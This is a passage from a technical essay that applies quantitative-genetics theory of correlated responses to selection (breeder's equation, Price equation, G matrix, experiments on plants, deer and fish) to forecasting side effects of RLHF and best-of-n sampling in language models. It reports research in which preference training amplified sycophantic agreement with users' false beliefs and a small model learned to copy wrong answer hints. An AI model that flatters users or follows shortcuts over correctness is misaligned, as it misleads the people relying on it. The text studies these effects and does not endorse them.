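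The predictions were accurate only because they included the covariances. When Zu and colleagues predicted each trait's response from its own variance and gradient alone, most predictions were far too small and many had the wrong sign. For example, the gradient on α-farnesene was negative, so bumblebee pollination favoured plants that produced less of it, other things being equal. The compound still increased because it was genetically correlated with height and other favoured traits. This is good evidence that a G matrix from unselected plants can predict side effects. But the gradients came from the selected generations, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could predict beforehand what bumblebees would favour.

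The hoverfly forecasts were poor. Most were indistinguishable from zero, those for flower size had the wrong sign, and only one scent changed in line with a forecast that was clearly different from zero. Zu and colleagues suspect that the G matrix changed, because these plants had evolved to pollinate themselves much more often, which reduces genetic variation. They could not check this because they had not recorded a pedigree for the insect-pollinated plants.

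Indirect effects can also cancel the response to direct selection. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, let female sand crickets move between two males and mated each female to the male she visited more often. From the third generation to the eleventh, the preferred males always called for longer than the rejected ones, but average calling time did not increase. In a simulation based on the G matrix, indirect effects from other features of the song offset the direct selection on calling time. Six song traits did respond to female choice, and the simulation matched the direction of all six changes. However, Roff estimated G in generation 11, after the selection had happened, so the simulation explains the changes only in hindsight.

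*Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, a study of ducks, has the same limitation, because its model used records from the selected generations. The selected trait, the number of fertile eggs, rose by 4.36, against a model estimate of 4.00, and the number of hatched ducklings rose by 2.79, against 2.60. This close agreement shows that the model fit past data well, but doesn't test whether it could have predicted the gains in advance.

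### Genetic change and visible change in red deer

On the Scottish island of Rum, red deer now give birth almost two weeks earlier than they did in the 1970s. Early calving is partly heritable, and females that calve early have more offspring over their lives. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues asked how much of the shift was a response to selection in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (2019). They predicted the genetic change first from calving date alone and then from calving date and the calf's birth weight together, and compared both predictions with estimates of the genetic change over 45 years, about six deer generations.

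| Quantity | Change in calving date (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from one trait | −1.45 | −3.01 to −0.60 |
| Forecast from two traits | −1.41 | −2.70 to +0.11 |
| Genetic change, from the trend in breeding values | −2.1 | −4.5 to +0.7 |
| Genetic change, from Robertson's theorem | −4.9 | −10.6 to −0.7 |
| Observed change in the deer | −12.3 | −14.5 to −10.1 |

The forecasts differ from the observed change by a factor of more than eight, but most of that gap is environmental, so it is not good evidence against the theory. Warmer mating seasons probably account for another 1.4 days. About five days remain unexplained, and Bonnet and colleagues attribute them to other non-genetic effects. The forecasts are much closer to the genetic estimates, and all the methods agree on the direction, which they did not for the Soay sheep. But the agreement is loose. The trend in breeding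 values has a 7% probability of being zero or positive, and 9% of simulations with drift alone produced a change at least as large.

Adding the second trait made almost no difference, because the genetic correlation between calving date and birth weight was only −0.16. The deer study therefore mostly tests predictions of how a trait responds to direct selection. The forecast also depended on the source of selection. The one-trait model predicted that calving would advance by 2.04 days when it used only females that died naturally, but that it would be delayed by 0.11 days when it used only culled females.

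### Why covariances change faster than variances

A genetic correlation calculated from responses to selection, like the one for the stalk-eyed flies, is called a realised genetic correlation. Falconer, in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, estimated one in mice by treating growth on a rich diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. He selected some lines for growth on the rich diet and others for growth on the poor diet, and in every generation he reared a few mice from each line on the other diet. This gave two estimates of the same correlation, one from each kind of line.

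The two estimates were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13. A genetic correlation cannot exceed 1, so the starting description no longer fitted the population. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, set out to explain results like these. (Robertson is the Alan Robertson of the theorem.) In the simplest case, a gene contributes

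$$2q(1-q)\,a\,b$$

to the genetic covariance, where $q$ is the frequency of one of its two variants and $a$ and $b$ are its effects on the two traits. Selection changes $q$, which changes the covariance.

Suppose a variant raises both traits and has a frequency of 0.2, so its contribution is $0.32\,ab$. If upward selection on one trait raises the frequency to 0.3, the contribution grows to $0.42\,ab$. If downward selection lowers it to 0.1, the contribution shrinks to $0.18\,ab$. The forecasts for the next generation of upward and downward selection were equal in size and opposite in direction at the start, but should now differ considerably in size. This could explain a 1957 fruit-fly experiment that Bohren and colleagues discuss. Selection for more bristles on one part of the body also raised the number on another part, but selection for fewer bristles had no such side effect.

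Covariances are also fragile because they can be small differences between large numbers. Every gene that affects a trait adds to its variance, but some genes add to the covariance of two traits and others subtract from it. Suppose the first kind contributes $+10$ and the second $-8$, for a covariance of 2. If selection cuts the positive contribution by a fifth, the covariance falls to zero. If each gene affects both traits equally strongly, the variance these genes contribute to each trait falls only from 18 to 16. A forecast based on the original values would still be roughly right for the selected trait, but it would wrongly predict that the other trait keeps changing too.

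Bohren and colleagues' simulations show how large the errors can become. In one model, all the genes had equal effects, and the covariance between traits 1 and 2 was positive at the start. One gene that raised trait 1 and lowered trait 2 began at a frequency of 0.2, and the others began at 0.5. Nine generations of selection for trait 2 raised trait 1 by 0.38 standard deviations, as expected, but nine generations of selection for trait 1 lowered trait 2 by 0.39 standard deviations. They concluded that asymmetry should be so common that a symmetrical result is perhaps more surprising, and that forecasts of correlated responses become outdated much sooner than forecasts of direct ones.

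Later experiments confirm that selection can change G quickly. In the tall *Brassica* line, the additive genetic variance of height fell to about 2.8 cm² within three generations, compared with about 23 cm² in the control and short lines. This loss of variance probably explains part of the shortfall in the tall line's height. *The devil in the details of life-history evolution* (Chippindale, Ngo and Rose, 2003) reported genetic correlations that reversed during selection on fruit-fly development.

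But G does not always change this much. Bohren and colleagues cite a 1953 experiment on the wing and thorax length of fruit flies in which realised correlations agreed well with those estimated beforehand. In *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations*, McGoey and Stinchcombe (2021) grew plants from three North American and three French populations in one field and found only moderate differences in their genetic variances and covariances. Using one field removed another source of instability, because a change of environment can alter G about as much as evolution does. According to Zu and colleagues, drift and fluctuating selection tend to destabilise G, while migration and mutation can stabilise it.

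### Chance differences between replicate lines

Small breeding populations add random error to every forecast. Le Rouzic and colleagues note that drift increases the variance among replicate lines by about $V_A/N_e$ per generation. Here $N_e$ is the effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In the maize example, protein has an additive variance of 1, and five rounds of selection for long ears should lower it by 1.8 points. With an effective population size of 25, the standard deviation due to drift after five rounds is

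$$\sqrt{5 \times \tfrac{1}{25}} \approx 0.45 \text{ points}.$$

A loss of 1.8 points would be easy to detect. But if the genetic correlation were −0.1 instead of −0.6, the predicted loss would be only 0.3 points, and many replicate lines would gain protein by chance.

Drift can also change the covariance. Gromko, Briot and colleagues (1991), in *Selection on Copulation Duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, found a predictable direct response but an unpredictable correlated response. Gromko (1995) attributed this kind of unpredictability to an interaction between pleiotropy and sampling. Two populations can have the same genetic correlation for different reasons. In one, nearly all the shared genes may affect the two traits in the same direction, while in the other many affect them in opposite directions and their effects largely cancel out. If each replicate line starts from a few parents,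 lines from the second population can lose different genes by chance and then diverge in the unselected trait, even under identical selection. Lascoux (1997), in *Unpredictability of Correlated Response to Selection*, replied that linkage and the initial gene frequencies also matter.

A forecaster who knows only G therefore knows the expected response but not how widely replicate lines will scatter around it over several generations.

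### Failures that drift and estimation error do not explain

Le Rouzic and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain. They selected medaka, a small Japanese fish, for body length at 75 days. For six generations, they bred the Large line from the biggest fish in their families, the Small line from the smallest, and the Control line from fish chosen regardless of size. Immature fish could not be parents, so the procedure also selected for early maturity. The records covered 5,285 fish. To keep the forecast independent of the outcome, the researchers estimated G only from the Control line and the generations before the lines separated. In these fish, size and maturity had a genetic correlation of 0.87.

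The Large line should have become much longer, with more fish mature by day 75, and the Small line should have become shorter and slightly slower to mature. But the Large line ended up only about 1 mm (about 6%) longer than the Control line, and almost all of that gain came in the first two generations. The Small line did not shrink relative to the Control line. Contrary to the predictions, fish matured later in the Large line and earlier in the Small line.

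The researchers repeated the forecast with many plausible G matrices and added simulated drift. The Large line's response still fell well outside the predicted range, and the Small line's was at its edge. They also considered 13 standard explanations for lopsided responses, including inbreeding and maternal effects, and found none convincing. When other researchers raised later generations in separate tanks, the difference between the lines was no greater. This is evidence against competition between tankmates, which had seemed a plausible explanation because fish in the Large line grew up with ever larger rivals.

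The estimated heritability of length was 0.30 in the fish used for the forecast but only about 0.15 when the selected lines were included, so the genetic variance available to selection may have been smaller than the forecast assumed. That would help to explain why size responded weakly, but not why maturity changed in the opposite direction to the forecast. The cause remains unknown, and one selected line in each direction is too few to estimate how often such a failure would recur.

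Zu and colleagues suggest that a hidden trade-off explains the flower sizes in *Brassica*. A plant that puts more of its resources into height has less left for flowers. But some plants acquire more resources than others and grow larger in every part, so height and flower size can be positively correlated despite the trade-off. A forecast for the first generation should still be accurate, but over several generations selection could use up the variation in how well plants acquire resources and expose the trade-off. The loss of genetic variance cannot explain the short line's larger flowers, because that line kept its variance in height. Nobody has tested the trade-off explanation directly.

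A more general criticism is that the breeder's equation is linear, meaning it assumes that a given genetic change always has the same effect on a trait. Real development involves thresholds and feedback, so the effect may depend on the rest of the organism's genes. In *Is evolution predictable?* (2020), Lisandro Milocco and Isaac Salazar-Ciudad simulated evolving populations, using a model of development to turn each individual's genes into several traits, and compared the responses with the forecasts of quantitative genetics. The two disagreed in roughly a third of generations, and the disagreements were systematic and depended strongly on which traits were under selection. Measuring more animals would not remove these errors, because they come from the nonlinear relationship between genes and traits.

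### How long a forecast lasts

Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, says that the genetic variances of the starting population are usually enough to predict a few generations of response, but have essentially no predictive power once gene frequencies have changed significantly. How soon this happens depends partly on the number of genes. In Bohren and colleagues' analysis, replacing each gene with $n$ smaller ones reduces the early asymmetry to between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ of its previous size, so replacing each gene with 100 would make it between a tenth and a hundredth as large.

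Accuracy also depends on how the effects of gene variants are distributed. In simulations from *Predicting long-term response to selection*, forecasts from the starting G matrix were very accurate when these effects were close to normally distributed, but they underestimated both direct and correlated responses when a few variants had very large effects.

Over much longer periods, G can still indicate the general direction of change. The biologist Dolph Schluter compared stickleback fish and other vertebrates and found that species tended to diverge in the direction in which genetic variation within a population is greatest. This bias lasted at least four million years, though it weakened with time. *The Paradox of Predictability Provides a Bridge Between Micro- and Macroevolution* describes a similar pattern more widely, in which traits that vary more within living populations have often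 diverged faster over millions of years. A breeder could not use either result to predict the size of next year's side effect.

For that purpose, forecasts have worked best when G came from the same stock under similar conditions, the genetic correlations were strong, and the breeder knew or could measure the selection. Falconer's two correlations agreed for four generations. The *Brassica* forecasts mostly got the direction of change right over three generations of artificial selection and nine generations of bumblebee pollination, but their intervals were too wide to test the predicted size of the changes closely. The medaka forecasts met the same conditions but still failed within six generations.

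## Preference training as selection among a model's own responses

A breeder's population is a herd or a field of maize. In preference fine-tuning, the closest counterpart is the set of responses that a model might give to one prompt. Each response has a frequency (its probability under the policy) and traits such as length, politeness or correctness. Training makes some responses more probable and others less, so the relative fitness of a response is the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

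$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the old policy, $w$ equals 1, as the Price equation requires.

Inheritance is much simpler than in maize. A response that becomes twice as probable is still the same text, and it is exactly as long and as correct as before. Its traits therefore have a heritability of 1, the transmission term is zero, and the average of a trait $s$ changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)$ alone. (Traits measured inside the model are an exception, discussed below.)

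Prompts correspond to families. Training can shift probability from one answer about tax law to another, but not from tax questions to requests for poems, because users choose the prompts. Selection therefore happens within families, much as the medaka researchers bred from the biggest fish in each family. The covariances below are calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, because pooling answers to different prompts can mislead. Suppose coding questions get long answers with high rewards, and greetings get short answers with low rewards. Length and reward are then correlated in the pooled data, but if they are unrelated among the answers to any single prompt, selection will not lengthen the answers.

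### The optimal policy

It is convenient to replace the KL coefficient $\tau$ with $\lambda = 1/\tau$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger selection. The ideal policy from the first section is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big].$$

Putting $\pi_\lambda$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

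$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\Big].$$

The left side is what RLHF maximises. On the right, only the last divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimum. Moving from the old frequencies to $\pi_\lambda$ is called an exponential tilt. Like selection, it multiplies each old frequency by a factor and rescales the results. Bayes' rule has the same form, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives Bayesian updating, gradient descent and natural selection from a single version of the Price equation.

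At the optimum, the fitness of a response is $e^{\lambda r}/Z$, and the selection term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(s,\ \frac{e^{\lambda r}}{Z}\right).$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) both prove this result. Its right side contains only the reference model and the reward, so a forecaster can estimate it before training by sampling responses and scoring them. This requires assuming that training reaches the optimum, because the Price equation alone does not give the fitnesses in advance.

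The early effect of selection is simpler still. The derivative of $\log\pi_\lambda$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[s] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[s\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,s).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the average of any trait $s$ changes with $\lambda$ at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r,s)$, so the linear rule $\Delta s \approx \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r,s)$ is a good approximation under weak selection.

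If a share $p$ of the responses have a yes-or-no trait, the trait's covariance with reward equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. Selection therefore cannot change a trait that the reference model never shows or always shows, whatever the reward.

Lande's equation also has a counterpart. If the reward is a weighted sum of traits, $r = \sum_j b_j s_j$, the linear rule becomes $\Delta s_k \approx \lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(s_k, s_j)\,b_j$. The selection gradient on trait $j$ is $\lambda b_j$, and the covariances among response traits replace $G$. A forecaster who uses $\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)$ directly does not need to know which traits the reward depends on, which is the same advantage that Robertson's theorem has over Lande's equation.

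### Four possible answers

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a factual question. Two are warm and get a reward of 1, and two are curt and get 0. One of the warm answers is wrong.

| Answer | Reward | Correct | Probability at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 0.497 |
| Warm | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 0.497 |
| Curt | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 |
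| Curt | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 |

The average reward is 0.5, the average correctness is 0.75, and the average of their product is 0.25, so the covariance is $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.75 = -0.125$. Rewarding warmth should therefore reduce accuracy, even though accuracy is not part of the reward.

At $\lambda = 1$, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.634, and the linear rule gives 0.625. At $\lambda = 5$, accuracy falls to 0.503, but the linear rule gives 0.125. The rule assumes that the covariance stays at −0.125, but it shrinks to −0.098 at $\lambda = 1$ and to −0.003 at $\lambda = 5$, because the curt answers have almost vanished and hardly any variation in reward is left. The tall *Brassica* line lost most of its genetic variance in height in much the same way. Accuracy cannot fall below 0.5 however large $\lambda$ becomes, since half of the warm answers are correct.

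A version of the breeder's equation predicts the loss of accuracy better. The slope of correctness on reward is $-0.125/0.25 = -0.5$. The average reward rises by 0.231 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 0.493 at $\lambda = 5$, and multiplying each gain by the slope gives the exact loss of accuracy. This works whenever the change in a response's probability depends only on its reward and the average of the trait is a linear function of reward. The relationship is always linear when there are only two reward levels, but it may be curved when there are many, and the prediction can then be wrong.

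A trait's covariance with reward can even predict the wrong direction of change. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses with extreme rewards can dominate under strong selection. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers. Two agree with a user's mistake and earn rewards of 3 and −2, and two correct it and earn 1 each. Agreement has the lower average reward, so its covariance with reward is negative, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ its share falls slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. At $\lambda = 1$, the answer with a reward of 3 has most of the probability, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 79%.

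### Selection intensity and KL divergence

Developers often report how far a policy has moved from the reference model as a KL divergence, so it is useful to express the change in a trait in those terms. Suppose that reward and trait are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ and correlation $\rho$. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{\lambda r}$ shifts its centre without changing its spread. The average reward rises by $\lambda\sigma_r^2$, and the average of the trait changes by $\lambda\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_s$. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is half the squared shift in reward, measured in standard deviations:

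$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_r^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\sigma_r = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Substituting this into the change in the trait gives

$$\Delta s = \rho\,\sigma_s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The breeders' formula for a correlated response is $i\,h_X h_Y r_A \sigma_{PY}$. With both heritabilities equal to 1, it becomes $i\,r_A\,\sigma_{PY}$, so $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is the selection intensity $i$. Doubling the intensity therefore requires four times the divergence. A divergence of 0.5 nats (units based on natural logarithms) gives an intensity of 1, 2 nats gives 2, and 8 nats gives 4. The maize breeder's intensity of 0.949 corresponds to 0.45 nats. If a quality score has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.1 with reward, a run that ends 8 nats from the reference model should lower the score by 4 points.

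The formula is exact when reward and trait are jointly normal. Otherwise it is an approximation that works best for small divergences. This applies to correctness, which is usually scored 0 or 1 and so can't be normal. In the four-answer example, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.632 at $\lambda = 1$, where the true value is 0.634, and 0.464 at $\lambda = 5$, where the true value is 0.503. At $\lambda = 5$ the formula is much closer than the linear rule, because the divergence levels off as the curt answers run out.

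A related result limits how much a trait can change under any policy, optimal or not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the average reward cannot rise by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if, under the reference model, the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Heavier tails loosen the limit. The proof works for any score of a response, so it also limits side effects. For an accuracy between 0 and 1, the limit is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a policy 0.02 nats from the reference model can lose at most 10 points of accuracy on the prompts where the divergence was measured. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which is too loose to be useful.

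Real training also gains less reward than the best achievable at the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit at each divergence from 10,000 samples per prompt, drawn from the models before preference training, though fewer than 1,000 were usually enough for a stable estimate. They studied two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, and answering harmful requests safely with a seven-billion-parameter model. PPO, GRPO and DPO all ended well below the limit on both tasks, even after an extensive search for good settings. Calculating $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ from a real run's divergence therefore overstates the selection intensity. The reward gain in standard deviations is a better measure, but a developer can observe it only after training. Some of the divergence that doesn't raise reward may also change traits in ways unrelated to their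 covariance with reward.

Estimation is hardest under strong selection. As $\lambda$ grows, a few high-reward samples dominate the average of $e^{\lambda r}$, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates converge more slowly. A response that is rare under the reference model but common under the optimum may be missing from the forecaster's sample.

### Best-of-n sampling as truncation selection

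Best-of-$n$ sampling uses a reward to select responses without training the reference model. The reference model produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is truncation selection within a family, where the breeder raises $n$ offspring and keeps the best.

Write $U(y)$ for the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties are negligible, best-of-n gives each response a fitness of $nU^{n-1}$, so the average of a trait changes by

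$$\Delta s = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s,\ U^{n-1}\big).$$

Shapira and colleagues derive this covariance form. With $n = 4$, a response at the very top has a fitness of 4 and a median response has a fitness of 0.5. The cut-off is softer than a breeder's fixed threshold because one response is selected even when all four samples are poor.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Papers often give this bound as the divergence itself, which is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the $n$ samples. The table compares the intensity that a divergence equal to this bound would allow with the intensity that best-of-n achieves when rewards are normally distributed. The latter is the expected maximum of $n$ standard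 normal draws.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | √(2KL) | Intensity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |

Best-of-n reaches more than 90% of the maximum in every row. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n also stayed close to the limit for $n$ up to 10,000, while the training methods did not.

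The bound can be very loose if only a few outcomes are possible. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the bound keeps growing with $n$. The same happens in the four-answer example because it has only two reward levels. Best-of-4 returns a warm answer 15 times out of 16, so accuracy falls to 0.531, and it cannot fall below 0.5 for any larger $n$.

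Because best-of-n does not change the model's weights, any change in its output is due only to selection. For the same reason, it cannot show how training on some prompts affects the answers to others.

### Following traits through training

Best-of-n is a single round of selection, whereas reinforcement learning makes many small updates. Soubki and colleagues treated each update as one generation. Write $T_t$ for the average of a trait after $t$ updates, $s_t$ for the trait's score at that point, and $\omega_t$ for the ratio of a response's probability after the next update to its probability before. In this notation, the Price equation is

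$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t],$$

with selection first and transmission second, where $\Delta s_t$ is the change in a fixed response's score. To estimate the selection term, Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from the old model, calculated the probability of the same responses under the new model, and took the covariance of the ratios with the trait.

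The first experiment used a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, small enough to calculate everything exactly. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of being rewarded, and a yes-or-no trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when its correlation with quality was positive and declined when it was negative. The calculated curve matched the true one, as an identity requires, so the simulation mainly tested how many samples the method needs. With 64 or more sampled responses per update, the cumulative estimate ended within 0.0052 of the true change, and with fewer samples the error reached 0.024.

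The next experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, while more accurate hints offer a shortcut. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

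To measure reliance on hints, the researchers showed the model 512 test questions with two different wrong hints. They recorded how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested that option, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of three runs with 50% accurate hints, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%. The measure stayed near zero with less accurate hints and in the control, where the model learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the test questions correctly without hints. In every condition, the final Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change.

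The three runs at 75% accuracy started from the same model and used the same reward rule, so a forecast from the starting covariance would have been the same for each. But not all of them ended up copying hints, and the forecast could not have predicted that difference. Breeders see similar variation among replicate lines.

The third experiment measured traits inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and scored each response by a feature's highest activation while the model processed it. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates, again rewarding correct answers. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so a feature's score for a fixed response could not change and the transmission term was zero. For the ten features that were correlated with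 reward at the start, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

When the researchers trained all the layers instead, transmission mattered for some features. Its average size was 55% of the observed change for features that were positively correlated with reward at the start, and 2% for those that were negatively correlated. In the first three updates, selection raised one feature by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature declined, whereas a forecast from its covariance with reward would have predicted an increase. Both effects had the same signs in fresh samples.

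These experiments show that the accounting works on real models, but it requires the updated model, so none of the estimates was a forecast. Frank's 2012 article made a related point about evolution, that without further assumptions the Price equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Soubki and colleagues say that forecasting a training run would require such assumptions about how the policy evolves, and they cite Lande's work as one possible model. Both of their language-model experiments also rewarded correct answers, so although copying hints is a real side effect, its size there is weak evidence of what happens when the reward is human preference.

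### Forecasts with rewards learned from preferences

Shapira and colleagues used rewards learned from preferences to forecast the direction of a side effect on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

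They then divided the prompts by which kind of response the reward favoured and applied best-of-n sampling with a different model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The predicted direction was therefore correct, and the prediction carried over from one model's responses to another's. However, best-of-n follows the selection equation by construction, so this tested whether the covariance could be measured reliably, not whether training follows the equation. The evidence from training was more limited. A model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from, but the researchers reported this only for all the prompts together.

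Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested forecasts on training itself. Reward models often overvalue headings, lists and length, and developers try to correct this by editing the reward model. If an edit changes the reward of each response by $\Delta r$, selection theory predicts that the trait will change by

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(s, \Delta r)\big]$$

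compared with training on the unedited reward. The constant $\kappa$ represents the strength of selection.

Wang and colleagues built eight reward models edited to raise or lower the reward for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth, the placebo, was retrained in the same way but with those rewards unchanged. The researchers trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with each reward model for 200 updates, making 54 runs, and fixed every forecast beforehand. They used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. Under two of the edits, responses grew so long that many hit the length limit, so they excluded those runs from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. The other six edits gave 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign in all six starting models, and all 20 signs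 were correct.

The covariances also explained 82% of the standardised change in headings, list markers and length. But the researchers had estimated $\kappa$ from the same runs, so this figure shows that the forecasts got the relative sizes of the changes right, not their absolute size. In a stricter test, which used three real upgrades of the reward model and kept $\kappa$ at its earlier value, the forecasts explained 66% of the change.

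Wang and colleagues also tried a forecast in the style of Lande's equation, multiplying the change in the value of each listed trait by the covariances among traits. It explained only 50%. Most of the shortfall was in length, because the edits changed how the reward models scored long responses but length was not among the traits given a value. Using the covariance with reward directly avoids this problem of omitted traits.

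Selection strength, $\kappa$, was harder to know in advance. If training reached the optimum, $\kappa$ would equal $1/\tau$, so halving the KL penalty $\tau$ would double the change. In the experiments, the penalty did not affect the initial change, as expected if $\kappa$ early in training is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. The change later levelled off at about half of what $1/\tau$ implies. A developer who estimated $\kappa$ as $1/\tau$ from the planned penalty would therefore overestimate the change.

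Some forecasts also soon became inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to predict how each edit would affect the gap between the reward model's scores and those of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 updates, the predicted ranking of the edits was almost right, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By update 200, the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed, although the genuine upgrades kept their order. When the researchers recalculated the covariance partway through training, it had grown or changed sign in some runs.

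All of these forecasts concerned the style and length of responses to new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Training can also change a model's arithmetic or translation even if no training prompt asks for either, and this effect must come through the weights that the model uses for all prompts.

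## Why prompts outside the training set are affected

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a polite greeting more probable also slightly changes the probabilities of the model's answers to an arithmetic problem. If the model were a giant lookup table with separate parameters for every prompt, training it to answer chat prompts politely would affect only the entries for those prompts, and its arithmetic could not change, however strong the selection.

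Pleiotropic genes, which affect more than one trait, create the same kind of link. Selecting a crop for long ears changes the frequencies of gene variants, and if some of those variants also affect protein, the protein content changes too. According to *An experimental test for genetic constraints in Drosophila melanogaster* (2012), the structure of the G matrix, which records the genetic variances and covariances of traits, depends on how mutations affect several traits at once and on how selection and drift change the frequencies of those mutations. In a language model, the counterpart of a mutation is a small weight change, which can affect several capabilities at once.

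### The effect of one update

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $c_k(\theta)$ for its score on capability $k$, and $R(\theta)$ for its average reward on the training prompts. The gradient $\nabla R$ lists how fast the reward rises as each weight increases. Plain gradient ascent moves every weight in proportion to its entry in this list, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$. Most optimisers rescale the entries first. If a matrix $M$ describes the rescaling, the update is

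$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,M\,\nabla R.$$

For a small update, the change in a capability is its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\Delta c_k \approx \nabla c_k^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla c_k^\top M\,\nabla R.$$

The error is of order $\eta^2$. In the lookup table, $\nabla R$ is zero except at the chat entries and $\nabla c_k$ is zero except at the arithmetic entries, so $\nabla c_k^\top M \nabla R$ is zero if $M$ rescales each weight separately. In a language model, both gradients usually have non-zero entries for many of the same weights. Arithmetic improves if these entries, weighted by their size and by $M$, mostly have the same sign in both gradients, and declines if they mostly have opposite signs.

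The same result can be written as a covariance among responses. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average reward is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ alone is zero, since the probabilities always add up to one. Therefore

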